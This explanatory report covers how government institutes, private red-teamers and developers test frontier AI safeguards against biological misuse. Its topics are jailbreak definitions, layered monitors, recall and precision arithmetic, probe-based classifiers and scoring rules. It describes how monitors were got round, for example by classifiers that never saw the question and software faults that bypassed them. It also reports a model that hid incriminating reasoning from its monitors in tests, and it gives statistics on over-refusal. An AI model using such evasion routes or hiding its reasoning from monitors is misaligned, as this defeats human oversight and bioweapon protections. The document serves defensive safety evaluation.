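# Government and third-party testing of frontier AI safeguards against biological misuse

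## Biological misuse, jailbreaks and the organisations that test

The companies that build the most capable AI models try to keep them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. They train the models to refuse such requests and add other protections in case the training fails. Government institutes and private groups, with the companies' permission, try to get past these safeguards, and the companies fix the weaknesses the testers find.

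One such finding came in the summer of 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI had given early access to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body. The institute's testers found several ways to get forbidden answers out of the model, but a separate monitoring program flagged the answers in all but one case. The remaining method got past every layer of protection. OpenAI disclosed this in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI wrote that it was patching the weakness, and that anyone developing the same attack on the public product would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account.

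### The harm and the thresholds

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes two routes to the harm these safeguards are meant to prevent. A model could help a novice acquire or make a known biological agent and use it, or it could help an expert create, modify and deploy one. The novice route defines OpenAI's formal threshold. Outside experts raised the second route while helping to map the danger, and OpenAI decided to guard against it as well.

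A model alone is not enough to complete either route. Access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). The model could add knowledge, such as an explanation of why an experiment failed. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much using a model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Vaccine and drug research relies on much of the same knowledge, so blocking all advanced biology would shut out many legitimate users. OpenAI therefore trains its models to refuse any explicit request for help with a weapon, and to answer questions about dual-use work such as virology or genetic engineering in general terms, without actionable steps.

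Strong protections take extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, so developers tie them to a capability level stated in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, calls this level "High". A model reaches it in biology when it could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to release a model at that level until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risk, because it considers it unacceptable to wait for an actual incident before choosing safeguards.

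Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a similar rule in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) defines the CBRN-3 threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections if a model reaches this threshold or if Anthropic has not established that the model is sufficiently far below it.

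Anthropic took the step first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). It kept Claude Sonnet 4, launched at the same time, at the lower level. OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and run code, and with GPT-5 three weeks later.

Both companies acted as a precaution. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections, and said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but its earlier models were already close to that threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could together push a model past it. The safeguard tests that summer therefore involved models that their developers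 suspected were dangerous but had not shown to be, which matters when judging how much harm a successful attack could have done. Anthropic has since revised its policy, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026.

### Jailbreaks and red-teaming

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its developer has forbidden. Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it with the owner's permission. Red-teamers who work on biological safeguards look for jailbreaks.

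A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests to the same system. A prompt that extracts one forbidden answer but doesn't work for other questions is still a jailbreak, but not a universal one.

Jailbreaks also vary in how much of the system they defeat. A deployed model's protections, together called its safeguard stack, are refusal training, monitors, account enforcement and rules about who gets access. Monitors, also called classifiers, are separate models that read the conversation and block or flag forbidden content. Account enforcement detects and bans users whose conversations are repeatedly flagged. An end-to-end jailbreak gets past every layer. A method that overcomes only the model's refusals may work in a laboratory but give a real user nothing, because a monitor blocks the answer before it reaches them.

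A jailbreak that works on almost any question may still fail against the monitors, and one that gets past every layer may do so for only one question. The GPT-5 attack was end-to-end, but OpenAI did not state what range of requests it covered.

### Why a universal jailbreak is the main worry

The concern with universal jailbreaks rests on an analysis of how a biological weapons project would proceed. OpenAI worked with specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology, including staff of SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risk, to set out the stages an attacker would have to pass through and identify the critical steps. OpenAI counts a step as critical if failure there would stop or significantly slow an attacker, if the step recurs across different kinds of attacker, and if AI would play a central part in completing it. OpenAI concluded from this work that an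 attacker would have to question the model persistently, over weeks or months, to cause harm.

Anthropic reached much the same view after consulting SecureBio, Deloitte and an expert workshop. It expects that non-experts would need dozens of queries over weeks or even months.

If that is right, a single answer is of little use to an attacker, who needs a method that works on question after question. The answers also have to stay accurate, since a novice cannot easily spot a mistake. Anthropic therefore concentrates on what it calls highly effective universal jailbreaks, which work across queries in the dangerous domain and leave the model's answers nearly as specific, detailed and correct as before. It treats both properties as matters of degree. It ranks a jailbreak of this kind that becomes public as the worst case, because people with no skill at attacking AI systems could then use it.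 Anthropic notes that when it first wrote its standard, almost anyone could easily find and use universal jailbreaks. An Anthropic risk report from February 2026 still had a separate heading for publicly known universal jailbreaks.

The long timescale also helps the defender, because a user who returns for weeks with suspicious questions gives the developer many chances to notice. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, Teran saw the central insight of OpenAI's design as looking for patterns of prolonged misuse instead of trying to stop every dangerous question. Teran left open how quickly OpenAI would in practice detect such a user and step in.

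For the same reason, Anthropic does not intend its ASL-3 measures to address non-universal jailbreaks or single facts that anyone can look up. A tester who extracts one such fact has therefore not shown that the safeguards fail at their stated purpose.

Anthropic itself raises the most direct objection to the assumption that misuse would involve persistent questioning. A novice might get a good plan in a short exchange and then spend months carrying it out without further help from the model. Anthropic says it cannot be confident about how likely this is. It considers the case less probable, because someone with months to spend would gain more from continued advice, and it has provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis. If that judgement is wrong, a jailbreak that worked only briefly could do serious damage, and banning the account afterwards would come too late. OpenAI considers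 a related possibility, in which a user gathers harmless-looking pieces of information over many sessions and combines them. It rates the risk as low, citing a test in which novices gained no significant uplift.

Persistent questioning is a reasonable working assumption for deciding where to put the strongest defences, but it has not been tested empirically. Anthropic's estimate of dozens of queries applies to non-experts, and an expert stuck at one step might need far fewer answers. SecureBio advised both Anthropic and OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The whole analysis also depends on expert judgement about events that have not happened. Anthropic describes the possibility of AI helping individuals obtain such weapons as "uncertain and not yet empirically established", and OpenAI says it will revisit its assumptions about attackers' motives and resources as conditions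 change.

### Who does the testing

UK AISI is the best-known government tester. The British government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its task is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 systems and covers models released up to October 2025. UK AISI has a team dedicated to safeguards, and it reports having found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

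UK AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI replaced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a change the Commerce Secretary announced in June 2025. NIST (2025) describes it as industry's primary point of contact within the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Its remit focuses more on commerce than UK AISI's, but both bodies tested GPT-5's capabilities and safeguards.

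The two governments had already published a joint test in November 2024. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* presented both institutes' results on the model, which Anthropic had released the month before. The technical report (US AISI, 2024) covered both the model's capabilities and how well its safeguards worked.

Private groups use other methods. FAR.AI, a research organisation, assigns specialists to a system for a short, intensive period, which suits a search for weaknesses that take expertise to find. Its test of GPT-5 took 80 hours within one week. Gray Swan, a security company, runs an online arena where many outside red-teamers attack the same target, which shows what a large and varied crowd will come up with. Participants made more than 28,000 attempts on GPT-5's biological safeguards.

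Developers also contract biologists directly. OpenAI explains that most people who are good at breaking AI systems know little about biological risk and may be unable to judge whether an answer is dangerous, while most biologists have no experience of exploiting a model's weaknesses. It therefore recruits both and pairs them in teams for its most sophisticated tests. For ChatGPT agent, it also used 16 people with both skills, each of whom had a doctorate relevant to biosafety and had taken part in its earlier red-teaming. Such testers can tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, but they are less independent than a government institute because the developer recruits them and sets their task.

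### Testing what a model can do and testing whether its safeguards hold

These organisations run two kinds of test, which reports of their results often fail to distinguish. A capability test measures what a model could do for an attacker if it had no safeguards. Testers typically give the model difficult questions and compare its score with that of human experts. Because testers could mistake a refusal for an inability to answer, developers may supply a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Eight members of SecureBio used one when they assessed ChatGPT agent. US AISI and UK AISI also measured capabilities in their joint test of OpenAI's model o1, comparing it with earlier models in cyber security, biology and software development.

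Developers use capability tests to judge whether a model has reached the threshold for extra protection, but the results can conflict. In the tests for GPT-5, every model that OpenAI compared beat the median specialist on 350 unpublished questions about troubleshooting in virology, yet all of them fell short of the median expert on 108 questions about faults in common laboratory protocols. Such scores are also a lower limit on what a model can do, since better prompting or further training might improve its performance. Both difficulties help to explain why the companies acted before they were sure that their models had reached the threshold.

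A safeguard test measures how much skill and effort an attacker needs to obtain what the developer has forbidden from a model with its safeguards in place. Testers report the jailbreaks they found, the layers of safeguards they passed and the hours they spent. These results do not show whether the model's answers would have been useful to anyone. UK AISI cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because compliance does not show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could have followed it. A complete jailbreak of a model that knows little about dangerous biology would be a serious engineering failure, but it would have few consequences.

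A developer cannot infer how well a model resists attack from how capable it is. UK AISI found almost no relation between general capability and resistance to attack (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit) in data from a public contest in which people attacked AI systems with many kinds of malicious request. It attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort the developer puts into building and testing them. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can follow a conversation that the weaker model monitoring it cannot.

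## How the layers of safeguards work together

When a user asked GPT-5 for detailed help with a dangerous pathogen in 2025, OpenAI's system relied on the model's own training, a quick check of the topic and a slower check of the content before showing any answer. OpenAI could then also review the user's account. It published test results for the training and both checks, which allow a rough estimate of how often a forbidden request would get past all three. The estimate is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, and some of the changes developers have made since then address the reasons for this.

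### One request, layer by layer

OpenAI used the same taxonomy of biological content to train the model, build the monitors and identify accounts for review. It based the taxonomy on its analysis of how an attacker would proceed. "Biological weaponization" is help with weapons work that has almost no legitimate use. "High-risk dual-use biology" is help that would meaningfully enable someone to design, modify, grow or deploy a self-replicating agent, even if that person is developing a vaccine. "Low-risk dual-use biology" is general explanation that would not directly equip anyone for laboratory work. Sharing the taxonomy keeps the layers consistent, but a mistake in it would affect every layer, and OpenAI acknowledges that experts do not fully agree on where to draw the lines.

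The first layer is the model, because it writes the answer. OpenAI used to train its models to either help fully or refuse, depending on whether its policy allowed the request. That worked for openly malicious requests but was unreliable when users hid their purpose. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", a form of training based on whether the answer is safe instead of what the user intends. A false cover story should then help the user less, because the limit on how much detail the model may give does not depend on the story.

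OpenAI set up two monitors for the model. The first is a small, fast classifier that determines whether content concerns biology. If it does, a slower language model, called the reasoning monitor, assigns the content to a category in the taxonomy, which determines whether the user may see it. Using the reasoning monitor only on content the classifier flags as biology-related saves computing power.

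Both monitors cover all traffic to GPT-5's main reasoning models. In each turn of a conversation, they scan the user's message, calls to outside tools and the final answer, so the system can block a request before the model answers it or withhold an answer already written. OpenAI acknowledged that users of ChatGPT agent, which ran the same monitors, might briefly see forbidden material in a summary of the model's reasoning or in the running record of its actions before the system blocked the final answer. OpenAI considered the risk limited because it did not expect these glimpses to contain enough detail to cause harm.

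Account enforcement works more slowly and looks at more than one exchange. OpenAI scans conversations for violations, and automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, decide whom to ban. It also tries to detect banned users who return under other accounts, and it may notify the police in extreme cases. Before releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested this process on two days of traffic from its red-teamers. The process queued every red-teamer active on those days for high-risk review, and staff banned their accounts. But red-teamers attack almost continuously, so the test does not show how soon the process would catch someone who asked a few careful questions a week.

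Enforcement is harder when people reach the model through another company's product, since one account at OpenAI may represent thousands of users. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an identifier that the other company can attach to each of its users, so OpenAI can ban one person without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI can also hold back answers to a flagged user until the monitor has finished checking them, or interrupt an answer partway through. Some business customers have agreements that OpenAI will keep no copy of the model's answers. OpenAI still screens those answers as the model produces them, but its reviewers have less history to examine afterwards.

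### Multiplying the test results

Recall is the share of dangerous items that a detector catches. If 100 conversations in a test contain forbidden material and a monitor flags 84 of them, its recall is 0.84.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5's main reasoning model, without a monitor, responded safely to 92.1% of a set of difficult prompts written by red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. The older model o3 responded safely to 82.9%. Recall was 96.0% for the topic classifier and 83.8% for the reasoning monitor.

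A reader might combine the figures as follows. The model fails on 1 − 0.921 = 0.079 of the hard prompts. The reasoning monitor can catch only what the classifier passes to it, so the two together catch 0.960 × 0.838 = 0.804 and miss 0.196. Multiplying the failures gives

0.079 × 0.196 ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5% of such prompts, roughly one in 65. (Multiplying all three failure rates directly would give 0.05%, but that would be correct only if the topic classifier could block content on its own. In this design a miss by either monitor lets the content through.)

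The three figures come from three different test sets, which is one reason to distrust the product. Only the 0.921 comes from prompts that experts wrote to defeat the model. OpenAI tested the topic classifier on a sample resembling ordinary traffic and chose its threshold so that recall would be at least 0.95. It tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and conversations near the boundary between high-risk and low-risk biology. OpenAI made both measurements for ChatGPT agent and reused them for GPT-5, reasoning that the monitors were the same. The classifier's recall may be too high for an attacker's disguised requests, which look unlike ordinary traffic, and the monitor's figure may be too low for plainly worded requests. Readers cannot tell from the published numbers which error is larger.

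The layers may also fail on the same prompts. The chance that everything fails is

P(model fails) × P(monitors miss, given that the model has failed).

The second factor should be the monitors' miss rate on prompts that have already got past the model, but OpenAI measured it on other material. If those prompts also tend to be harder for the monitors to catch, the factor is higher than 0.196. In the extreme case, the monitors miss all of them, and the whole system lets through 7.9% instead of 1.5%.

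OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives figures that suggest how much overlapping failures can matter. On a set of difficult biological examples, OpenAI's newer monitors had a recall of 87.7% for prompts and 89.7% for the model's answers. If the two checks failed independently, both would miss about 1.3% of cases (0.123 × 0.103). The overall recall was 94.8%, so 5.2% got through, about four times as many. The comparison is rough because OpenAI does not state that all three figures cover exactly the same conversations, but overlapping failures would produce this pattern.

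An average also doesn't show how successes are distributed across prompts, which matters because an attacker looks for the exceptions. Two very different systems could both let through 1.5% of forbidden prompts. In one, every forbidden prompt has the same small chance of success, so a person who needs two dozen answers faces hundreds of refusals and probably a ban. The other blocks nearly everything but has a universal jailbreak, and an attacker who finds it can get all two dozen answers.

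A test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to the attacker's position. OpenAI used automated attackers that could study the model's replies and change their approach over several turns. It counted a defence as successful only if the model gave no unsafe help across a set number of attempts, so the score falls as the attacker gets more tries. OpenAI ran this test on the model alone, without monitors, and did not limit it to biology. On the public product, each failed attempt can also add to the evidence against the attacker's account, an effect that neither the test nor the multiplication includes.

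### The cost of high recall

A detector that flags everything has perfect recall but usually has low precision, which is the share of flagged items that it was meant to catch. Most classifiers produce a score and flag whatever exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous content but also flags more harmless content, so recall rises and precision usually falls. OpenAI favoured recall, accepting that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses.

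The topic classifier had a precision of 0.737, so about 26 of every 100 items it flagged had nothing to do with biology. These mistakes do little harm, because the reasoning monitor reads the flagged content next and can let it through. The reasoning monitor had a precision of 0.647, so about 35 of every 100 items it flagged in the test were biology that the policy allows. When that happens, the user doesn't get an answer.

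The share of blocked conversations that are innocent could be higher or lower in real use than the test's 35%. The test contained an unusual number of borderline cases, which are harder to judge than everyday questions. On the other hand, dangerous requests are much rarer in real traffic, and rarity lowers precision. Suppose a monitor screens 10,000 harmless conversations about biology and 10 dangerous ones. If it catches 8 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks 100 harmless conversations, and its precision is about 7%. OpenAI published recall but not precision for the GPT-5.6 monitors, so outsiders cannot tell whether the balance between the two has improved.

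The model itself can also be too cautious. During the tests of ChatGPT agent, red-teamers reported 25 cases in which it was needlessly conservative about safe biology. OpenAI has since tracked the problem with a set of harmless prompts about advanced biology. GPT-5.4 avoided unnecessary refusals on 69.6% of them, GPT-5.5 on 91.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, on 98.9%. Sol was slightly less safe than GPT-5.5 on the dangerous prompts, scoring 94.3% against 95.8% for the most severe category and 91.1% against 92.6% for dual-use requests. OpenAI reports these scores for the model without its monitors, which may still block an answer the model was willing to give.

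Even a more accurate classifier could block legitimate scientists, because a virologist working on a vaccine may need help that the taxonomy lists as high-risk dual use. OpenAI's remedy is trusted access, a less restricted service for vetted users. In 2025 it was building a programme for customers in fields such as biodefence and the life sciences, and it considered their biosafety, security and intended use before admitting them. The model would give them detailed answers on dual-use topics but still refuse to help with weaponisation.

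By July 2026 this had become Trusted Access for Biology Research, which is open to organisations. OpenAI verifies each institution, reviews its planned use and continues to monitor what it does. A researcher without a suitable institution presumably stays under the general limits. The programme also moves some of the risk outside OpenAI's systems, because anyone who took over a vetted laboratory's account could get more help than an ordinary user. OpenAI acknowledges that safety depends partly on the participants' controls, but considers the risk minimal because of its vetting.

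### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has worked on the same trade-off for Claude. Its Constitutional Classifiers are monitors trained on synthetic conversations, which Anthropic generates from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what content is allowed and forbidden. The first generation, from 2025, used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its practical use.

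Splitting the work in this way also left a gap, because a classifier that checks an answer without the question can mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one. Attackers exploited this, but their methods often made the model less capable. When the Anthropic team applied two of these methods to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The team replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question as the model writes. Testers then found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the original pair.

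Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation needed in two steps. First, they added a less computationally demanding classifier that screened all traffic and passed only about 10% of it to the stronger one. Later, they replaced this first classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it produces a long list of internal numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange appears. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with openly available models, a probe needed about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier needed about 8 billion.

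Training a probe for live use poses a particular problem. The label "harmful" applies to a whole conversation, but the probe has to judge it word by word, and a conversation that ends badly may begin innocently. The team therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not trigger it, and gave most weight in training to the passages that the probe rated as most harmful. In the finished system the probe watches every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, a separate language model that reads the text. The system then combines their scores:

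final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

This combination is relevant to the problem of layers failing together. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Pairing the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers, although the probe used far less compute. A second check is more useful when it draws on different evidence, and the probe uses the model's internal state, while the external classifier has only the text.

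The table compares the four versions. In it, a "serious weakness" is an attack that drew harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as an undefended model's.

| Version | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
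| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe with external classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final version used about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. Anthropic measured its refusal rate at 0.05% on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. The original system refused 0.38%, but most of the drop came before the probe was added. Anthropic's rebuilt version of the first generation already refused only 0.073%, and the two versions just before the final one refused slightly less than the final one did. The 0.05% is also an average across all kinds of queries. Most users would hardly notice one refusal in 2,000, but the refusals may fall mainly on the few who ask about biology or chemistry, and the probe by itself flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the external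 classifiers did.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final version. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an undefended model would give. This is good evidence that the large saving did not noticeably weaken the defence. It is weaker evidence that the defence improved, because a rate based on a single discovery is very uncertain. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed only one or two serious weaknesses.

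Universal jailbreaks can exist even when bounty participants find none. No one in Anthropic's bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage version that answered all eight questions in such detail, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The team also learned that software faults in the surrounding system could work as jailbreaks, for example by keeping a conversation from reaching the classifier.

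### OpenAI's changes in 2026

OpenAI has kept the basic arrangement. In September 2026, it listed its defences against cyber misuse as trained refusals, system-level classifiers and later detection of abuse, much as it had for biology a year earlier. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI made a change similar to Anthropic's, adding classifiers that read the activations of Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in the family. In higher-risk uses, if the activations suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the text going to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then blocks the answer or lets it continue.

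In the 2025 system, content that the topic classifier missed never reached the reasoning monitor. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI runs classifiers based on activations alongside an updated version of the older kind, and passes content to the reasoning monitor if any of them flags it. It also trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, which it says is meant to make their failures less correlated. The monitors restrict some dual-use help that the model has not learned to refuse, so they may still stop a user who gets past the model's refusals.

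Account enforcement has become more graduated. Before banning a user, OpenAI can watch the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or withdraw advanced biological capabilities. It calls enforcement a "coarse tool" in a field where valuable work can look suspicious. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, links account enforcement to the model's own refusals. According to the *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Earlier suspicious behaviour can therefore make the model less helpful later, even if the user is a scientist who was flagged by mistake.

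OpenAI also reports that Astra is much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol but that its reasoning is harder to monitor. The model has more control over the reasoning it writes before answering and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI observed this mainly in tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors while sabotaging a task or concealing its abilities. These tests did not involve users seeking biological help. The finding matters for biological safeguards to the extent that they monitor the model's reasoning as well as its answers. In 2025, FAR.AI warned that ChatGPT agent's defences relied so heavily on monitoring during reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could become a single point of failure.

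## What counts as a universal jailbreak and how it is scored

Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found five attacks on its two-stage classifiers that each drew detailed answers to at least six of the eight test questions, but no attack drew detailed answers to all eight. When Anthropic introduced the classifiers, it called a jailbreak universal if it consistently worked on a majority of the questions, a definition all five would have met. Cunningham and colleagues looked for an attack that worked on all eight, and by that standard the participants found no universal jailbreak.

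Every safeguard test depends on what claim the testers choose to test, which forbidden requests they use, what they count as a harmful answer, and how many harmful answers a method must produce to count as universal.

### The claim

A usage policy tells users what they may not do, which gives testers nothing to measure. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), UK AISI recommends that developers rewrite the policy as a requirement for the safeguards. For example, a ban on using the model for malicious cyber attacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and state its assumptions. A biological requirement might be that a novice working alone cannot get reliable help over several months. One forbidden answer would not show that the safeguards had failed this requirement,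 though it would if the requirement were that the model never gives forbidden help.

In the first of UK AISI's five steps, the developer states the requirement. Second, it lists its safeguards, including those that stop an attacker from getting harmful help from the system, those that keep attackers from reaching the system, and those that keep the other protections effective over time. Third, it collects evidence that the safeguards work. The evidence can come from red-teaming, from running the system on existing sets of prompts or from automated attacks, and UK AISI wants third parties to gather some of it or assess what the developer has gathered. Fourth, the developer plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear after release. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient and writes a justification. UK AISI suggests showing the justification to outside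 reviewers and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

UK AISI describes the full procedure in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which it released with a short template of concrete questions for developers to answer about their own safeguards. It hopes that a common format will make evaluations more rigorous and easier to share. However, the developer still sets the requirement and judges the evidence, so it could set a weak requirement and meet it with a weak test. Outside review is the main protection against this. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) later addressed how test results could support a decision to release a model. It includes an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

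US AISI's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft of the voluntary guidelines NIST AI 800-1, recommends giving the red team a clearly defined task and a measure of success, and comparing its expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. For chemical and biological misuse, the draft describes three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. If the red team is weaker than the attacker it represents, the developer can compensate by making the team's task easier, for example by dividing it into parts.

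Red teams cannot safely carry out a biological attack, so they work on a substitute task. US AISI's draft guidance advises making the substitute at least as easy as the real task, so that if a capable team fails at it, an attacker would probably fail at the real one. The draft suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside the finished product. It recommends a margin of safety for what attackers may learn after release, with a larger margin where the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain. US AISI acknowledges that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate under real conditions.

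### The forbidden requests

Testers can't try every forbidden request, so they choose a sample. Anthropic's eight questions concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With so few questions, a rule that requires success on all of them can miss a very effective jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak works on 90% of all forbidden requests, and the eight questions are a random selection from them. If success on one question does not affect success on another, the chance that it works on all eight is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so the rule would miss it more often than not. The chance that it works on at least six is about 0.96.

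The sample can also include requests that no model should refuse, so a model may be safe even if it answers most of the sample. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study of jailbreaks. The models in that study had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. Some of the prompts asked about topics that no reasonable reading of the companies' policies would forbid, such as the subscription model of adult websites. Of ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and her colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable.

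Experts disagree about where high-risk dual-use help in biology begins. Testers who count every answer to a borderline question as a failure make the safeguards look worse than they are. If they ask only openly malicious questions, they test the part of the policy that is easiest to enforce, although a real attacker would have good reason to disguise the work as ordinary research. OpenAI's "safe completions" make scoring harder, because a general answer without practical detail may be the intended response. A tester who records only whether the model refused would count that answer as a success for the attacker.

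Testers also need to ask each question without a jailbreak first, or they could credit the jailbreak with answers the system would have given anyway. UK AISI found that protection can be uneven even within one category of misuse, with systems answering some malicious requests directly.

Outsiders can rarely judge whether a biological test used suitable questions. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is sensible but means readers have to trust its choice of tasks.

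### Scoring an answer

In Anthropic's published scoring procedure, a model without safeguards first answers each test question. A language model then uses those answers to write a rubric listing the key information a good answer should contain. When a red-teamer submits an attack, a grading model checks how many rubric items each answer covers. If the undefended model's answer covered 20 items and the jailbroken answer covers 12, the score is 60%. Anthropic treats an answer that scores at least 50% as harmful. It calls a score of at least 75% a "strong pass" and pays the red-teamer slightly more for it.

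In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) instructed their grading model to consider whether an answer used terms in the right context, showed technical understanding and offered concrete steps, because counting keywords could credit a wrong answer. They also let an incomplete answer count if it made significant progress.

The comparison with an undefended model shows whether a poor answer reflects a gap in the model's knowledge. If the undefended model does better, either the safeguards worked or the attack made the model less capable, as two methods did to Claude Opus 4. UK AISI uses a similar comparison and reports that its universal jailbreaks reliably extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

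Even a high score does not establish that an answer would help anyone. The undefended model may be wrong, and if its mistakes enter the rubric, the grader will reward a jailbroken answer for repeating them. An answer that covers half the rubric may also provide much less than half the help, because a plan missing one essential step can fail completely. When UK AISI tests how well models write laboratory instructions, a score below five on its ten-point scale means that at least one essential component is missing. It has also had some of the instructions carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores reflect what works. Safeguard tests rarely go that far. UK AISI's warning that compliance may not indicate risk therefore applies most strongly to tests that count only whether the model complied. Comparing the answer with an undefended model's reduces the problem, but a novice might still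 be unable to follow the answer.

### An example with ten requests

Suppose testers try two methods on ten forbidden requests. Method A gets answers to nine, but they are vague, and each contains only 30% of the information in an undefended model's answer. Method B gets answers to four, each with 95% of that information. Each method gets nothing on its remaining requests.

| Measure or rule | Method A | Method B |
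|---|---|---|
| Requests answered at all | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Requests answered with at least half the undefended detail | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average detail over all ten requests | 27% | 38% |
| Universal if it gets any answer to a majority of requests | Yes | No |
| Universal if it gets at least half the detail on a majority | No | No |
| Universal if it gets at least half the detail on all ten | No | No |

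Method A gives vague answers, so it is a complete failure if the required detail is 50% and a universal jailbreak if it is 25%. Method B is never universal under these rules, but it is probably more dangerous. If its four answers cover the steps an attacker could not manage alone, the other six requests may hardly matter. OpenAI's analysis of critical steps suggests that some requests should count more than others, but a simple tally weights them equally.

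With a threshold of half the detail, the testers could truthfully report that they had found no universal jailbreak, but the report would be misleading if it left out method B. It could mislead even more if they had also found two other narrow methods that together got answers to the remaining six requests. An attacker could then use the three methods to get answers to every request, although none of them was close to universal. Finding and combining several methods would take the attacker more work than using one.

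For its later tests, Anthropic raised the payments for universal jailbreaks and reduced them for attacks that answered fewer questions. This directs effort towards the threat Anthropic fears most, but narrower attacks may go undetected because participants have less reason to look for them.

### What the measures miss

Researchers often report an attack success rate. The name suggests the share of attempts that succeed, but as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, it usually means the share of requests for which the attacker reached the goal. That makes the number of attempts per request very important. In one study they examined, the researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. They had collected 392 answers per request with their own method and used the best one, but had allowed the rival only one. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success,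 the chance of at least one success in 392 is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98.

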